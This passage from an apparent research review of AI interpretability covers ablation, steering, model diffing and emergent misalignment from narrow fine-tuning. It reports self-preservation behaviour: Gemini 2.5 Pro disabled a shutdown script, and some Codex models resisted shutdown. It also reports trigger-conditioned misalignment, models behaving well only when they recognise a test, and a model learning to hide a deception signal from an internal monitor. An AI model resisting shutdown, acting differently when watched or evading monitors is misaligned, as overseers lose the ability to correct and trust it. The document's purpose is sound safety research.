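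In one experiment, the researchers disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who got such a clean result from a brain might conclude that the disabled part was specialised for the one behaviour it affected.

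Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and none is specialised for a game. Suppose that, of the games tested, only Donkey Kong uses a certain instruction when it starts. Breaking a transistor needed for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong among those games, but it might also stop many games that nobody tested.

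The transistor in this example is part of the mechanism that runs Donkey Kong. It switches on and off as the game starts, and removing it stops the game. But it is a mistake to define its function by the behaviour the researcher happened to measure. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they ablate an attention head, see the model become less truthful and call the head a "truthfulness head".

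An engineer would instead explain that the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the circuits that carry it out. To add two numbers, for instance, it sends them from temporary stores called registers to an arithmetic unit and saves the result. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Someone who knows this can predict that a broken adder will disrupt any program that relies on addition, including programs that nobody has written yet.

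Jonas and Kording also discuss stricter tests of understanding. One, from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, is whether a person could repair a broken system. Another is whether they could describe a part's inputs, outputs and the steps between them accurately enough for an artificial part to replace it. The list of transistors that stop each game would not be enough to pass either test.

The interventions in the processor study were badly suited to its question, so the study doesn't show that interventions are useless. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single mathematical operation. Instead it was starting a video game, which uses a great many operations at once. Interpretability researchers can often isolate a single operation by comparing prompts that differ in one word, and they can copy values between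 runs as well as delete parts. The study is most relevant as a caution about broad behaviours, such as truthfulness or refusal, and about experiments that rely on ablation alone.

### Control without explanation

Anyone can make a chat model talk about coffee by asking it to, without knowing anything about its weights. Methods that act on a model's internals should work at least as well as prompting before their success counts as a benefit of understanding.

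*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) treats intervention both as a basic goal of interpretability and as a way to test explanations. If a feature represents references to Paris, increasing it should make the model mention Paris more often.

They tested four methods that translate activations into something people can read: linear probes, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens multiplies an activation from the middle of the network by the matrix that normally produces the final word scores, which shows the words the model would favour if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a learned correction. To intervene, they translated an activation into readable features, increased one of them, and translated the result back.

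The test covered ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and used 210 open-ended prompts that could plausibly lead to any of them. It included four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, and measured whether the topic appeared and whether the text still made sense.

The lenses did best on these topics, but all the methods worked inconsistently across topics and models. They often made the text less coherent, and on balance they did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. Bhalla and colleagues report similar results from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues that compared steering with other ways of controlling a model, such as prompting and fine-tuning.

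The lenses' success may also be weak evidence of how a model represents coffee. Their features are the words in the model's vocabulary, so increasing the "coffee" feature is close to pushing the model towards writing "coffee". Researchers have to label a sparse autoencoder's features themselves, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect that wrong labels caused many of the failures. An intervention might therefore fail because the label was wrong, the translation back into activations was poor, or the model doesn't use the feature.

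These models were small, the tasks were deliberately easy, and steering has improved since. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, September 2026) provides a more recent comparison, in models that use tools such as a flight search. These models have to decide whether to call a tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly or decline. Li and Li trained a probe to detect activations associated with a particular kind of wrong decision, and steered the model towards the right action when the probe detected them.

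On Qwen3-8B, steering corrected 40 wrong decisions and made no correct ones wrong. For comparison, Li and Li used the same probe without changing the activations, adding a fixed amount to the model's final scores for the possible actions. This corrected 41 decisions and made 2 correct ones wrong. Steering replaced one error with another in 14 cases, compared with 21 for the score adjustment, but the difference was not statistically significant. The probe provided useful information about when to act, but changing the model's internal computation had little clear advantage over changing its output.

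Mistral-7B is an even clearer case of control without explanation. Steering it in the direction Li and Li chose produced a net gain of 12 correct decisions, while 20 random directions of the same size gained 29 on average and reversing the chosen direction gained 19. The model's decisions improved, but probably not for the proposed reason. Li and Li rely on secondary records for this model, so they conclude only that the evidence for the direction is insufficient.

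The direction clearly mattered in some other models. In each of three tests whose settings Li and Li had fixed in advance, the chosen direction beat all 59 random ones. Without the random directions for comparison, these successes would have looked much like the gain in Mistral.

### Readable information without control

Researchers can also find information in a model without being able to use it to change the model's behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues discuss this as the "predict/control discrepancy", in which the features that best predict a behaviour are often not the ones that best steer it.

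Li and Li measured both probing and steering on Qwen2.5-7B. They scored the probe by the probability that it would rank a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The score stayed at about 0.96 from layer 16 to layer 22. Steering results varied much more, with a net gain of 13 decisions at layer 16 and 46 at layer 20 on the data used for choosing settings. The probe scores therefore gave no reason to prefer layer 20 for steering.

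This was an exploratory analysis of one model, and the layer may not fully explain the results. The steering vectors varied in length from about 2 to 14 across these layers, so some interventions may have been stronger than others. Li and Li attribute the failure at layer 16 to a vector that was poorly aligned with the main direction of variation in the data. If so, a better vector might have worked there, just as optimized edits worked at attention heads where Wang and Veitch's first attempts failed.

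In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026), Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues searched much more widely for a way to steer a model. They trained a model with 3 million parameters, small enough to test at every layer and component, to solve arithmetic puzzles. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can backtrack from dead ends.

In a simpler version, the numbers might be 2, 5 and 10, and the target 52. Multiplying 5 by 10 leaves 50 and 2, which add up to 52. Multiplying 2 by 5 instead leaves two 10s, which no single operation can combine to make 52. A computer can therefore check both whether the target is still reachable after each step and whether the model's final answer is right.

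Probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with a score that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues then looked for directions that would improve the model's reasoning. They took some from the probes and others from the average difference between successful and unsuccessful attempts. They also optimized vectors directly to make correct answers more likely.

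None of these consistently helped. The table shows some results from steering attention heads, where the directions had been most stable, on 256 new puzzles.

| How they found the direction | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference, best result | 5 | 4 |
| Direct optimization, best result | 5 | 3 |
| Probe, steering all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering at more points in the reasoning changed more answers, mostly for the worse. It also changed how long the model reasoned and how often it backtracked, so the interventions did affect the model, but not in a useful way.

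One possible reason is that the direction records how the reasoning is going without controlling it, just as moving a fuel gauge's needle to "full" doesn't add petrol to the tank. The right next step also differs from puzzle to puzzle, and a single fixed vector can't contain them all. Nwadike and colleagues suggest instead that correctness may have a nonlinear structure that this kind of steering can't capture. Their results don't distinguish between these possibilities, and a much larger model might behave differently.

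They also cite studies in which steering other aspects of reasoning, such as how much a model reflects or how often it switches approach, did raise accuracy. This fits the fuel gauge interpretation. Reflection is part of how the model reaches an answer, so changing it can change the answer, whereas correctness is a property of the result.

The probe still provides a kind of knowledge. Someone could use it to flag answers that are probably wrong without intervening on the model. But they couldn't learn from it what would have made those answers right, which an explanation in Woodward's sense should include.

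### Predicting the side effects

A researcher who can steer a model may still be unable to predict how steering will affect a particular decision. Li and Li give their most detailed results for the model Phi-3.5-mini, separating outcomes that a single score would combine. The probe triggered steering on 293 decisions.

| Decision before steering | Right afterwards | Wrong in a new way | Same error as before |
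|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong | 107 | 46 | 47 |
| 93 right | 41 | 52 | Not applicable |

Steering corrected 107 of the wrong decisions (77%) and spoiled 52 of the right ones (56%). The net gain of 55 was well above the 14 from a random direction, but steering was only moderately more likely to change a wrong decision than a right one.

Li and Li illustrate how this can happen with three requests that lead a model to call a flight search. Steering makes the model ask the user for more information each time. If the user left out the departure city, asking is correct. If the user wants something the tool can't provide, the model should decline, so steering has replaced one mistake with another. If the user has already supplied everything, the search was correct and steering has introduced a mistake.

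Someone who knows that steering pushes the model from searching to asking, whatever the request, can predict all three of these outcomes, even without knowing which components carry out the intervention. That person understands the intervention better than someone who knows only that it gains 55 decisions overall and can't predict any of the outcomes, though both can apply it in exactly the same way.

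### Understanding as a matter of degree

The ability to change a model's behaviour is a small amount of understanding. Researchers understand more when they can predict the results of a wider range of new interventions, including failures and side effects, before running the experiments. The following abilities are roughly in order of difficulty.

| What the researcher can predict | Example |
|---|---|
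| That a change will work on prompts like those already tested | A steering direction chosen because it produced the desired text |
| Where it will fail and what else it will alter | Knowing that steering replaces tool calls with questions |
| What the same change will do when the rest of the task is different | The state-tracking experiment, in which an edited state led to the right result for a new move |
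| What will happen after changes to other parts, alone or together | An engineer's knowledge of the processor |

Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names is near the bottom of the table, but it only partly meets the last standard. It correctly predicted one kind of mistake GPT-2 makes, but not the effects of removing sets of attention heads chosen to expose gaps in the account.

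Such a scale is easy to abuse, because a researcher can invent any number of interventions with obvious results. The results are more informative if somebody else chooses the interventions, or if the researcher searches for the ones most likely to prove the explanation wrong, as Wang and colleagues did. Even then, the scale can't rank rival explanations that pass all the same tests.

However, a prediction shows understanding only if the researcher can work it out from an account much simpler than the network, without running the intervention first. Jonas and Kording could perfectly predict the effect of removing any transistor by running their simulation without it, and anyone with a copy of a neural network can do the same. A second network trained to forecast the effects of steering might not meet this standard either, because it could be accurate but just as hard to explain as the first.

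Predicting individual cases is harder than predicting averages, and the top two rungs of the causal ladder differ in the same way. A full account of the steering in Phi-3.5-mini would let us predict which 52 of the 93 correct decisions it would spoil. The probe's confidence didn't help predict this, because it was about the same for the decisions that steering spoiled as for those that survived. Even when Li and Li steered only where the probe was at least 90% confident, more than half of the correct decisions they steered became wrong.

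## What is learnt by explaining a model after it has been tampered with?

Tampering gives researchers two versions of a network that differ by a known change. They can compare the internals before and after, form a hypothesis about what the change did, and test it with a different intervention. This can settle questions that tampering alone cannot, such as whether unlearning blocked an answer or cancelled it.

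### An old ability under a small change

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used this approach to find out whether fine-tuning deletes a model's existing abilities, alters them slightly or makes the model rely more on other abilities. To tell these possibilities apart, they trained small transformers on tasks whose rules they had written themselves.

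In one experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to count a letter in a string, nearly always the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer either by counting b or by counting a and adding 1. On a string with four a's and nine b's, the second method would give 5 instead of 9. The fine-tuned model did well only on strings that followed the training pattern, which suggests that it had learnt to add 1 to its count of a. Jain and colleagues call this added step a "wrapper" around the old ability.

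To find the wrapper, they searched for neurons whose removal would most improve the model's counting of a. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which keeps each weight change small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the new one worse. Deleting so few neurons is unlikely to have taught the model to count, so the old ability had probably survived fine-tuning.

In most settings, a linear probe could also read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's activations. The probe did less well when the learning rate was higher and the model had rarely counted b before fine-tuning.

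Finally, they retrained the models to count a. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in the original training, and about 3,000 if it had been rare. A control model that had originally learnt to count b needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. Retraining therefore gives the weakest evidence for the models in which b had been rare, even though pruning those models gave the clearest evidence of a wrapper. Retraining can show that an ability survived, as in Deeb and Roger's later experiments, but pruning also showed how few neurons were keeping the model from using it.

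Jain and colleagues checked the result on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. One fine-tuning method had reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same as in a control model never trained on twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 44% or 56% of stories, depending on the learning rate used earlier, compared with 31% for the control. The gap is smaller than in some of the counting experiments, but in the same direction.

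### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that does not appear in the training data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026; first released in February 2025) describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

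Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They ran three controls, and none led to similar behaviour:

- fine-tuning on secure code
- fine-tuning on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching
- fine-tuning the model to comply with harmful requests

The second control suggests that the flawed code alone did not cause the misalignment, and the researchers suspect that the intention implied by the code mattered. The third control helps distinguish emergent misalignment from an ordinary loss of safeguards. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with them did not become broadly malicious.

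The effect also appeared in a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, so it can't depend on that training. These experiments narrowed down what in the data caused the misbehaviour but did not show what had changed inside the network.

### Comparing the internals before and after

Model diffing looks for interpretable differences between a model's internals before and after further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on wrong advice in any of these areas made the model broadly misaligned, whether the mistakes were subtle or obvious, while training on correct advice did not. The researchers then used model diffing to look for the cause of the misalignment.

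They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, and worked through four steps:

1. They ran the models on 44 test questions and subtracted each feature's average activation before fine-tuning from its average afterwards.
2. They took the 1,000 features that had increased most and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.
3. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
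4. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction and examined the texts on which each feature was most active.

The strongest feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responded to jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character without the usual restraints. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour.

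This led to a possible explanation. While learning to predict text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious character because such a character is more likely to give that advice. The character's other habits then appear in answers on unrelated subjects.

If this is right, the toxic persona should make bad advice easier to predict even in a model never fine-tuned on it. The researchers added the feature to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted the answers in each training set. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, fell on every set of wrong advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. This is stronger evidence than the upward steering, because the researchers had selected the ten features for their ability to cause misalignment but not for this effect.

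The comparison could also distinguish between models whose behaviour looked similar. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary answers and code written by people, some of the models also gave misaligned answers. But those answers tended to appear together with incoherent ones, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different effect, which they could not have told from the misalignment score alone.

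The explanation is still incomplete. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models, and steering may not have recreated those models' normal computation.

The claim that these characters come from pretraining has a further problem. The researchers trained their dictionary of features only on the base model, so it was poorly suited to revealing a feature that fine-tuning had created. Crosscoders are better suited to this because they learn one dictionary from the base and fine-tuned models together.

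### Does a little good data reverse the change?

Emergent misalignment seemed easy to undo. The OpenAI researchers retrained the insecure-code model on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps lowered the score to 0.5%, although the advice had nothing to do with code.

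But a low score didn't mean the model had returned to its original state. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature was still more active than in the original GPT-4o. In broader tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The researchers suggest that health advice mainly stopped the effects of training on insecure code from spreading to other subjects, whereas secure code did more to reverse what the model had learnt about coding.

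In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust this kind of recovery is. They alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model a second time, so its apparent resistance had depended on this superficial difference in the data.

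They also checked an internal sign of emergent misalignment that earlier researchers had reported, a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes during training. A turn appeared in the first phase of their experiment but not in the later ones, so it wasn't a reliable indicator of whether the model was misaligned.

Misbehaviour may also remain but appear only in certain contexts. Betley and colleagues had already trained models that were misaligned only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. *Conditional misalignment: common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers* (2026) raises the same concern about attempted remedies. Researchers who retrain a model therefore need to test it in contexts like those of the original bad examples as well as on general questions.

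### Replications and rival explanations

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that found the basic effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, even when researchers trained only a single very small LoRA adapter.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) also found persona features in four open-weight models, which they compared before and after fine-tuning in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm and deception became stronger, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering with a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could bring misaligned models almost back to their original rates of misaligned answers. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text related to these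 features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a structure in a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad advice. Nadaf gave the model each answer twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same both times, the difference between the activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences lay in similar subspaces across four unrelated areas.

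Nadaf then removed this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size made no difference. In a separate experiment, he added the subspace's contents to the original model, and up to 45.4% of its answers became misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same size had no such effect. These controls make it much harder to attribute the results to general disruption.

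However, removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may be why the broad misalignment disappeared. This is also one author's study of one model. Because that model had already been trained as an assistant, the study doesn't show that the structure came from pretraining. Nadaf also didn't reproduce the original contrast between kinds of code. In his tests, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for models trained on the same code framed as educational.

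*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct instead of only shifting the assistant towards a harmful one. To separate the two explanations, the paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the answers it originally gave when playing various characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, this collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

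Fine-tuning data may not need to be malicious to produce misaligned answers. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a position paper, describes fine-tuning models on unusual but harmless preferences. Of the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) counted as misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.0% after training on explicitly misaligned code. Either harmless data can sometimes produce the same effect, or the usual score also counts something other than misalignment.

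The score itself is open to doubt. Nadaf points out that Betley and colleagues' rate of 20% came from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a wider set of 48. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that rates shift substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour and pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It says researchers still dispute why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

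### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The OpenAI researchers already knew what misbehaviour they were explaining. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether model diffing could reveal, without access to the training data, what a model had been fine-tuned on.

They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the differences between their activations at the first five tokens. They interpreted this average difference in two ways. One method, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt designed to make the model output related words. The other steers the fine-tuned model by adding it to the model's activations during text generation. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the related words included "culinary", and the steered model produced baking instructions in response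 to an unrelated request.

To check that they weren't reading too much into such clues, Minder and colleagues gave them to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, some that had learnt false facts and some trained to hide a secret word. Another model scored the agent's answers from 1 to 5. A score of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the broad subject, and a score of 4 or more required specific details.

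| What the agent could use | Models with a score of at least 2 | Models with a score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |

The researchers suspected that the traces came from overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time, even when reading about something else. They tested this by replacing only the part of each activation that lay along the average difference, d:

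new activation = fine-tuned activation − its part along d + the original model's part along d

If the constant signal helps only with the training data, removing it should raise the loss there and lower it on ordinary text. The loss on the training data rose in all three models. On ordinary text, it fell in two of them and rose slightly in the third, but control directions had a similar effect in that model. The control directions were differences between pairs of the original model's activations, since a random direction might have no effect simply because later layers are insensitive to it.

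Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary document for every ten training documents had a substantial effect, and when the amounts were equal, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one model, though, the added text also made it harder to instil the false facts.

These results suggest that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to interpret. When Minder and colleagues examined models with broad chat training, they found few or no traces. Researchers often create narrowly trained models to study how misbehaviour might arise in ordinary development, but a method that works on them may fail on a model trained on many subjects. The OpenAI researchers raise a similar concern about their own study, in which the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour was easy to reproduce. They found the toxic persona feature without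 using the test questions, but it ranked 58th by increase in activation, and they did not test whether someone unaware of the misbehaviour would have recognised the feature's importance.

### Predicting the result before tampering

All of these explanations came after the model was changed, but some of the measurements could give an earlier warning. In the OpenAI experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad. The usual tests did not show misalignment until the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's effect on the original model's loss could also help distinguish datasets of wrong advice from datasets of correct advice before any fine-tuning.

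In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) come closer to predicting the outcome for particular questions. They used a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Nadaf made a related forecast by calculating how the first training step would shift the model's preference between an aligned and a misaligned answer to each question. The predicted shifts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with those he measured during training, up to step 375. But most of the correlation reflected how easily the model's preference on each question could change, even when it was trained on the educational code.

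These forecasts predict which data will cause misalignment and which questions will reveal it, but not which safeguards will resist tampering. Jain and colleagues' findings suggest measurements that researchers could use to predict resistance, such as whether a probe can still read a suppressed ability and how few neurons need to be removed to restore it. A fair test would use these measurements to rank models with equally good unlearning scores before anyone attacked them. The forecast would also have to be more accurate than one based on behaviour alone, such as how much knowledge returns after a single step of retraining.

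## Does AI safety work need the explanation, or only the intervention?

Some interpretability researchers think safety work depends on explaining how models compute. Others think it can rely on interventions that work, even if nobody fully understands why. In December 2025, researchers at two AI companies published opposing views within a week of each other.

### Judging interpretability by results

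In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks because progress had been disappointing. Self-repair made it hard to get clear results from causal interventions, and sparse autoencoders still made significant errors when reconstructing activations.

The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task on today's models to stand in for it (a "proxy task"), and tries the simplest methods first. For example, if the aim is to discover hidden goals in future models, researchers can train a current model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. A proxy task can therefore test understanding as well as control.

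They concluded from their own work on sparse autoencoders that they needed such tasks. They spent much of 2024 on the method and judged progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations from a few features, but they couldn't say how accurate it needed to be. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false.

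Sometimes the simplest method doesn't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They still relied on an explanation, and tested it, but it wasn't mechanistic. However, another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

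Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the tampering study by Che and colleagues, has argued since 2023 that researchers should judge interpretability as engineering. He thinks a tool proves useful when someone uses it to predict how a model will handle interesting new inputs, to guide edits that control the model, or to replace the model with a simpler reverse-engineered version. He objects to grading mechanistic methods more leniently than simpler methods that do the same job. His later case for tampering tests also puts measurable results first, but his standard for interpretability goes beyond control, because predicting a model's behavior and reverse-engineering it require knowledge that a working steering vector doesn't provide. He thinks studying internal mechanisms matters most for failures that only a rare trigger reveals, though he doesn't consider it the only way to find them.

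### The case against looking for mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, a billionth of the size. They argue that if such a short description captured everything the model does, a much simpler model could do the same job. A short explanation leaves out details, including the unusual cases in which risks often arise.

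A model's size is an argument against trying to explain all of it at once, but a single behaviour may have a short explanation. Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 chooses between two names fits in a paragraph. Unusual cases are a more serious problem than size, and even that account failed its hardest test.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that seem to matter most to a decision. Some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. Another example is DeepMind's months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers found components involved in one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

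Part of this record comes from a neighbouring field, since Barez and colleagues classify saliency maps separately from mechanistic methods. Useful results have also appeared since the essay was published in May 2025. For instance, the OpenAI researchers' toxic persona feature became more active before the usual tests detected any misalignment.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. They report that it has made models more honest and harder to attack without explaining individual neurons or circuits. But researchers who use it still have to establish what a pattern represents. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies more generally that networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems built by people.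 Researchers can certainly record and rerun a network more easily than a brain, but having built it helps them less, because training produced the mechanism.

### The case for full explanations

Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defends the goal that Nanda's team gave up. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but presents the post as his personal opinion. He gives two reasons for wanting to understand networks fully.

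Behaviour alone may not distinguish between two hypotheses, such as whether a model is honest or only pretending to be. Gao compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by making a program print a few values at a time. Each experiment reveals a little and may mislead, whereas a debugger, which shows the program's internal state directly, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

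His second reason is that future models will probably be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working. A programmer who fixes a program by changing settings until it works, for example, can't tell which update will break it again.

Gao also thinks that researchers can measure progress towards full explanations. His team trains new models with very few connections, so that their circuits are easier to read. The attention heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have 1,664 channels in all, whereas Gao reports explaining behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. His team uses a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value over all the training text instead of over sentences from the same task.

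However, the comparison is between a model built to be readable and one that wasn't, and Gao only guesses that his team could extend the method to existing models. He also acknowledges that every existing interpretability method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise.

A commenter on Gao's post objects that the goal is unattainable because nobody could keep all of a large model's detail in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. A defender of full explanations could settle for strong but incomplete evidence, though the commenter doubts that this would differ much from the pragmatic approach.

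Another commenter defends Gao by pointing out a weakness in partial methods. If developers use an internal signal of deception to decide how to train a model, the model may learn to hide the signal instead of to stop deceiving. A deeper explanation might be harder to evade and could help developers correct the cause of the deception.

The two camps disagree more about how to allocate effort than about the value of explanations. Nanda and colleagues call full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", but want researchers to judge it by what it achieves on real tasks, and want work to be useful within about ten years. In a reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would be useful. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from small improvements. We can't tell from either argument whether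 a particular safety claim needs an explanation, which is easier to judge from a real example.

### Making a model less aware of a test

Developers often test models in invented situations, such as one where the model could destroy evidence without being caught. A model that recognises the test might behave well for that reason alone. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. More realistic tests may not remove it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in real use, so a model could reasonably suspect that such a task is a test.

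In 2025, Anthropic tried changing the model instead. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on tests of that model, describes 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For one of these, the researchers subtracted the model's activations on "The following is a real scenario" from its activations on "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each vector at every token.

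| Test | How often the model said it was being tested | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with steering | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to misbehave, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

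As a control, the researchers steered the model away from ten random autoencoder features on the first test. This caused a smaller drop in its comments about being tested, and the model never took a misaligned action. They also steered a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training, which misbehaved more than the final version and, with some vectors, more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic therefore concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness, but that training had also improved it in other ways.

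Nanda and colleagues use this case as their main example of useful work without deep understanding, and describe it as using a model's internals for control rather than interpretability. They say steering revealed that Sonnet 4.5 was misaligned at a rate of roughly 8%. But 8% to 9% was the highest rate from any of the 14 vectors, and most of the others gave between 0% and 5%. Treating the highest figure as the model's true rate would require explaining why that vector removed evaluation awareness better than the rest and changed nothing else that mattered.

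### What did the steering remove?

Anthropic's experiment shows that a small change to Sonnet 4.5's internals can make it misbehave on these prompts. What this implies about the model's behaviour in real use depends on what the change removed.

| What steering may have removed | What the extra misbehaviour suggests about real use |
|---|---|
| Recognition of the test | The model may behave the same way when it believes a situation is real |
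| Suspicion of anything fake or malicious | Little, because in real use the model would still be suspicious |
| Some of its ethical restraint | Little, because in real use the restraint would still be there |
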